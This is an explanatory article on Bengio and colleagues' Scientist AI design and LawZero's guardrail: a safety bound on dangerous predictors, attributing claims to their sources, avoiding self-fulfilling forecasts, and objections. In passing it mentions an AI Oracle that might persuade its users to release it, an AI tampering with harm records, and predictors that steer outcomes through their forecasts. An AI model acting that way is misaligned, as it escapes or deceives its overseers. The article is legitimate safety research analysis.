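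They tested the guardrail on a simulated set of ten slot machines. Each machine has up to ten features, and its average payout is the number of its features that count. The agent must infer which features count from 1,024 equally likely combinations. A payout above a threshold causes an explosion and ends the game, so the agent's reward conflicts with safety. Over 10,000 games of at most 25 rounds, a guardrail with α near 0 blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. With α near 1, it blocked few actions and explosions were frequent. Intermediate values of α did about as well as averaging the theories' estimates. For actions with a true 50 per cent chance of an explosion, guardrails with a large α usually underestimated the danger. The theorem gives no guarantee when α exceeds 1/1,024, so it does not cover the intermediate values.

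The bound also depends on how people record harm. The theories "harm occurred" and "someone recorded harm" predict the same data until the recording fails, so data cannot separate them before then. After a failure, the data favour the second, which is wrong. With a small enough α, both theories probably stay on the list until the first failure. While they do, the guardrail can block an action that would tamper with the records, provided that the true theory counts tampering as harm.

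### Separating "someone claimed x" from "x"

A trained network can only approximate the posterior, and its errors might serve some goal. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) considered an AI that can only answer questions but might try to persuade its users to release it. One remedy the paper proposed was to let the AI choose only from answers believed to be safe.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed training a predictor, called *Scientist AI*, that never acquires such a goal. Yoshua Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presented the formal safety argument a year later.

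People write text for their own purposes, and a model that imitates the text may pick up those purposes. In the 2026 design, a statement enters the training data as plain fact only if it is a direct measurement, the output of a program or a proven result. Everything else becomes a record that a certain source said it at a certain time. For example, the false claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards becomes the true statement that the Flat Earth Society's website claimed this in 2025.

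The predictor has to infer why the source made the claim, and one possible reason is that the claim is true. Suppose a drug has an even chance of working. Its maker would announce success with probability 95 per cent if it works and 80 per cent if it doesn't, so an announcement raises the probability that the drug works only to 54 per cent. An independent laboratory would report success with probability 80 per cent if the drug works and 5 per cent if it doesn't, so its report multiplies the odds by 16 and raises the probability to 94 per cent. The predictor should answer differently depending on whether a user asks if the drug works or what its maker would say.

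This works only if "the drug works" comes to mean that the drug works, rather than that experts will agree it does. Both readings fit the data as long as the experts are right. This ambiguity is behind Friedl and colleagues' impossibility theorem. Bengio and colleagues reply that the factual reading is usually simpler, because one fact can explain measurements, papers and translations from many sources at once. They treat this as an assumption to test. It seems reasonable for things people measure often, but weaker for things nobody observes directly, such as intentions. The predictor may also have knowledge that it cannot put into words. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk on getting AI systems to report what they know, Bengio says that such a system may leave out some of its knowledge but will not lie.

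### Training that ignores the effects of predictions

A forecast that a bank will fail can cause the failure by prompting depositors to withdraw their money. If developers reward a system whenever its published forecasts come true, training favours self-fulfilling forecasts. The 2026 design rules this out. The developers fix the dataset before training, and the objective, the updates and the choice of which version to keep must not depend on the effects of releasing answers. Later observations can go into the dataset for a new training run.

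The predictor still learns to predict those effects. If publishing a 5 per cent forecast of failure would lead to a 5 per cent chance of failure, and publishing a 90 per cent forecast would lead to a 90 per cent chance, both forecasts would be accurate. Separate code therefore chooses between them by an explicit rule, such as preferring the less harmful one. The 2025 proposal was instead to make forecasts for an imagined world in which the AI does not exist or has no influence. That also prevents self-fulfilling forecasts, but the forecasts then describe a different world from their users' own.

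The formal condition is a symmetry. If two futures are equally likely under the prior given the past, swapping them must not change how training treats a predictor. Bengio and colleagues prove that the exact posterior has this symmetry. In their example, a point moves left or right along a line, and published forecasts influence each step. A symmetric predictor that pulls the point towards +5 on one side must pull equally towards −5 on the other, so it cannot steer the point to +5 from everywhere. It could still steer the point to 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. The protection this symmetry gives in the real world depends on how many such swaps exist, which Bengio and colleagues do not analyse.

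### The guardrail and the bound

The designers specify a harmful event H. Before releasing an answer, the system predicts the log-odds of H with and without the release, and it withholds the answer if releasing it would raise them by α or more (a different α from the one in the 2024 rule). Suppose α = 0.5. An answer that raises the probability of H from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000 roughly triples the odds, which raises the log-odds by about 1.1, so the system withholds it. The system would release an answer that raises the probability from 50 to 60 per cent, because the log-odds rise by only 0.41. A threshold of this kind therefore suits rare harms better than likely ones.

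This guardrail uses the average over theories. In the committee example, that average was 0.87 per cent, while the cautious list could give 60 per cent. The guardrail is less likely to block everything, but it no longer bounds the harm under the true theory.

A predictor is *dangerous* if deploying it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of H by more than a set limit, as judged by the exact posterior. Training involves chance, so it has some probability of producing a dangerous predictor. The bound on that probability takes four steps:

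1. Sort all possible predictors into narrow bands by their training loss.
2. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when the weights are random.
3. Let C be the largest factor by which training increases that share in any band.
4. After training, the share in every band is at most C × R, so the overall probability is too.

If R is 10⁻¹² and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a billion. If C is as large as 1/R, the bound is 1 and tells us nothing. The proof is simple, and nobody can calculate either number in practice, so the safety case depends mainly on the other premises:

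| Premise or result | Status |
|---|---|
| The probability of a dangerous predictor is at most C × R | Proved, if C is finite |
| Dangerous predictors are rare in every band (R is tiny) | Argued |
| Training does not favour them much (C is small) | Argued |
| Factual statements keep their intended meaning | Argued |
| Some candidate model of the world is correct, and the same causal laws govern past and future | Assumed |
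| The data are informative, and nobody selected them to steer the outcome | Assumed |
| The objective has the posterior as its only optimum, and training approaches it | Required of the design, then assumed |
| Confident errors become rare with enough computation | Proved from the previous premise |
| With the exact posterior, the guardrail keeps the total added risk within the limit | Assumed |
| Withholding an answer is safe | Assumed |

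The assumption about total risk is a strong one. If each of 100 released answers raised the log-odds of H by 0.1 and the increases added up, the odds would rise about 22,000-fold, even though each answer passed a threshold of 0.5.

### Hazards missing from the data

More computation on the same data brings the predictor closer to the posterior, but the posterior may itself be wrong. Suppose a new solvent is poisonous and nothing in the data distinguishes it from thousands of harmless ones. The posterior assigns almost no added risk to its recipe, so a perfectly trained predictor does the same and the guardrail releases the recipe. The theorem holds even if people die as a result, because its measure of danger is the posterior's estimate. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this limit and leave open whether a finite dataset reveals the relevant hazards.

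The predictor may also differ from the posterior on rare questions. The convergence assumption covers a growing share of users' questions but not all of them, so the predictor can still be confidently wrong where a mistake matters most.

Hostile hypotheses in the prior are another possible source of error. Bengio and colleagues answer that a posterior that gives substantial probability to a malicious agent will also predict the harm that agent does, so the guardrail will become more restrictive. That is a good answer for hypotheses about hostile agents acting in our world, but it does not address a hypothesis that predicts well for years and then assigns a low probability of harm to a harmful action.

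### Are dangerous predictors rare?

The argument that R is tiny starts from the idea that serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. In one example, the guardrail monitors a mental-health chatbot, and severe harm to 100 users requires the guardrail to misjudge 100 critical moments for each user. If these 10,000 mistakes were independent and each had a probability of 1 per cent, the chance of making all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues call the figure illustrative, and their theorem does not assume independence.

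They also give a geometric version. Suppose a predictor's errors on a million questions form a vector that points in a random direction. On average, any given 10,000 questions then account for 1 per cent of the total squared error. By their formula, the chance that those questions account for 2 per cent or more is at most about 10⁻⁸⁵⁰.

But a network's errors are not independent, because the same weights produce every answer. One simple mistake, such as rating flattery as harmless, could cause all 10,000 misjudgements. If one predictor in a million in some band makes that mistake, R is at least one in a million. Mingard and colleagues found that random weights strongly favour simple functions, which makes shared mistakes more likely than a calculation assuming independence suggests. In Mishra and colleagues' experiments, a habit of choosing option A spread from mathematics questions to questions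 about killing.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate can fail if harmful errors lie in directions in which predictors commonly vary. They reply that a dangerous predictor must also keep its other answers accurate and consistent, since its loss would otherwise rise. That requirement would expose crude mistakes, but it would do less against a mistake that affects few training questions, even though the design reserves a minimum share of training for safety questions. At present there is no good reason to believe an estimate anywhere near 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

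The case for a small C is stronger, because the training doesn't reward harm. In a LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, one participant similarly argued that training signals based on outcomes make dangerous agents more likely. But training could still favour dangerous predictors by accident, if they share a feature that lowers the loss.

Bengio and colleagues propose searching for dangerous predictors among those with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it. To show with 99 per cent confidence that fewer than one training run in a billion yields a dangerous predictor, one would have to train about 4.6 billion models independently and find them all safe. The researchers' fallback argument needs neither R nor C. With unlimited computation, the predictor matches the posterior, so it is safe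 if the guardrail is adequate. This supports the claim in the 2025 proposal by Bengio and colleagues that more computing power makes the system safer, but it does not establish how much is enough.

### Practical training and the main objections

Today's leading systems do not meet these conditions because their training rewards answers that users approve of, as LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) points out. A company also breaks the rule against selecting for consequences if it releases two versions and keeps the one with better results in use. The 2026 design does not start from an existing language model. It specifies what converting text into attributed claims must achieve but gives no algorithm for doing it.

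*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a LessWrong post, objects that a system cannot learn causes without acting or making causal assumptions. It adds that a predictor unable to explore will fall behind laboratories whose systems can. A commenter answered that useful assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes usually precede effects. The data can also include experiments that people have already run. Bengio and colleagues add that separate, auditable code can search databases or run simulations and give the results to the predictor. This answers the objection in principle, but whether the predictor and this code together would keep up with systems trained to explore is an empirical question.

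The same post points out that an honest answer to "How can cancer be cured?" might include building an AI agent to do it. The guardrail should withhold that answer if the predictor expects it to cause the specified harm, so the protection depends on how H is defined and how accurate the forecast is. An honest predictor can also become part of an agent if other software asks it which action is most likely to achieve some goal. LawZero says its safety case does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or larger agents built on the predictor, although it is working on such agents.

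The 2026 paper reports no experiments. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The predictor will first be used to estimate the risk of actions proposed by other companies' models, such as Claude and Gemini, and to block any whose risk exceeds a threshold.
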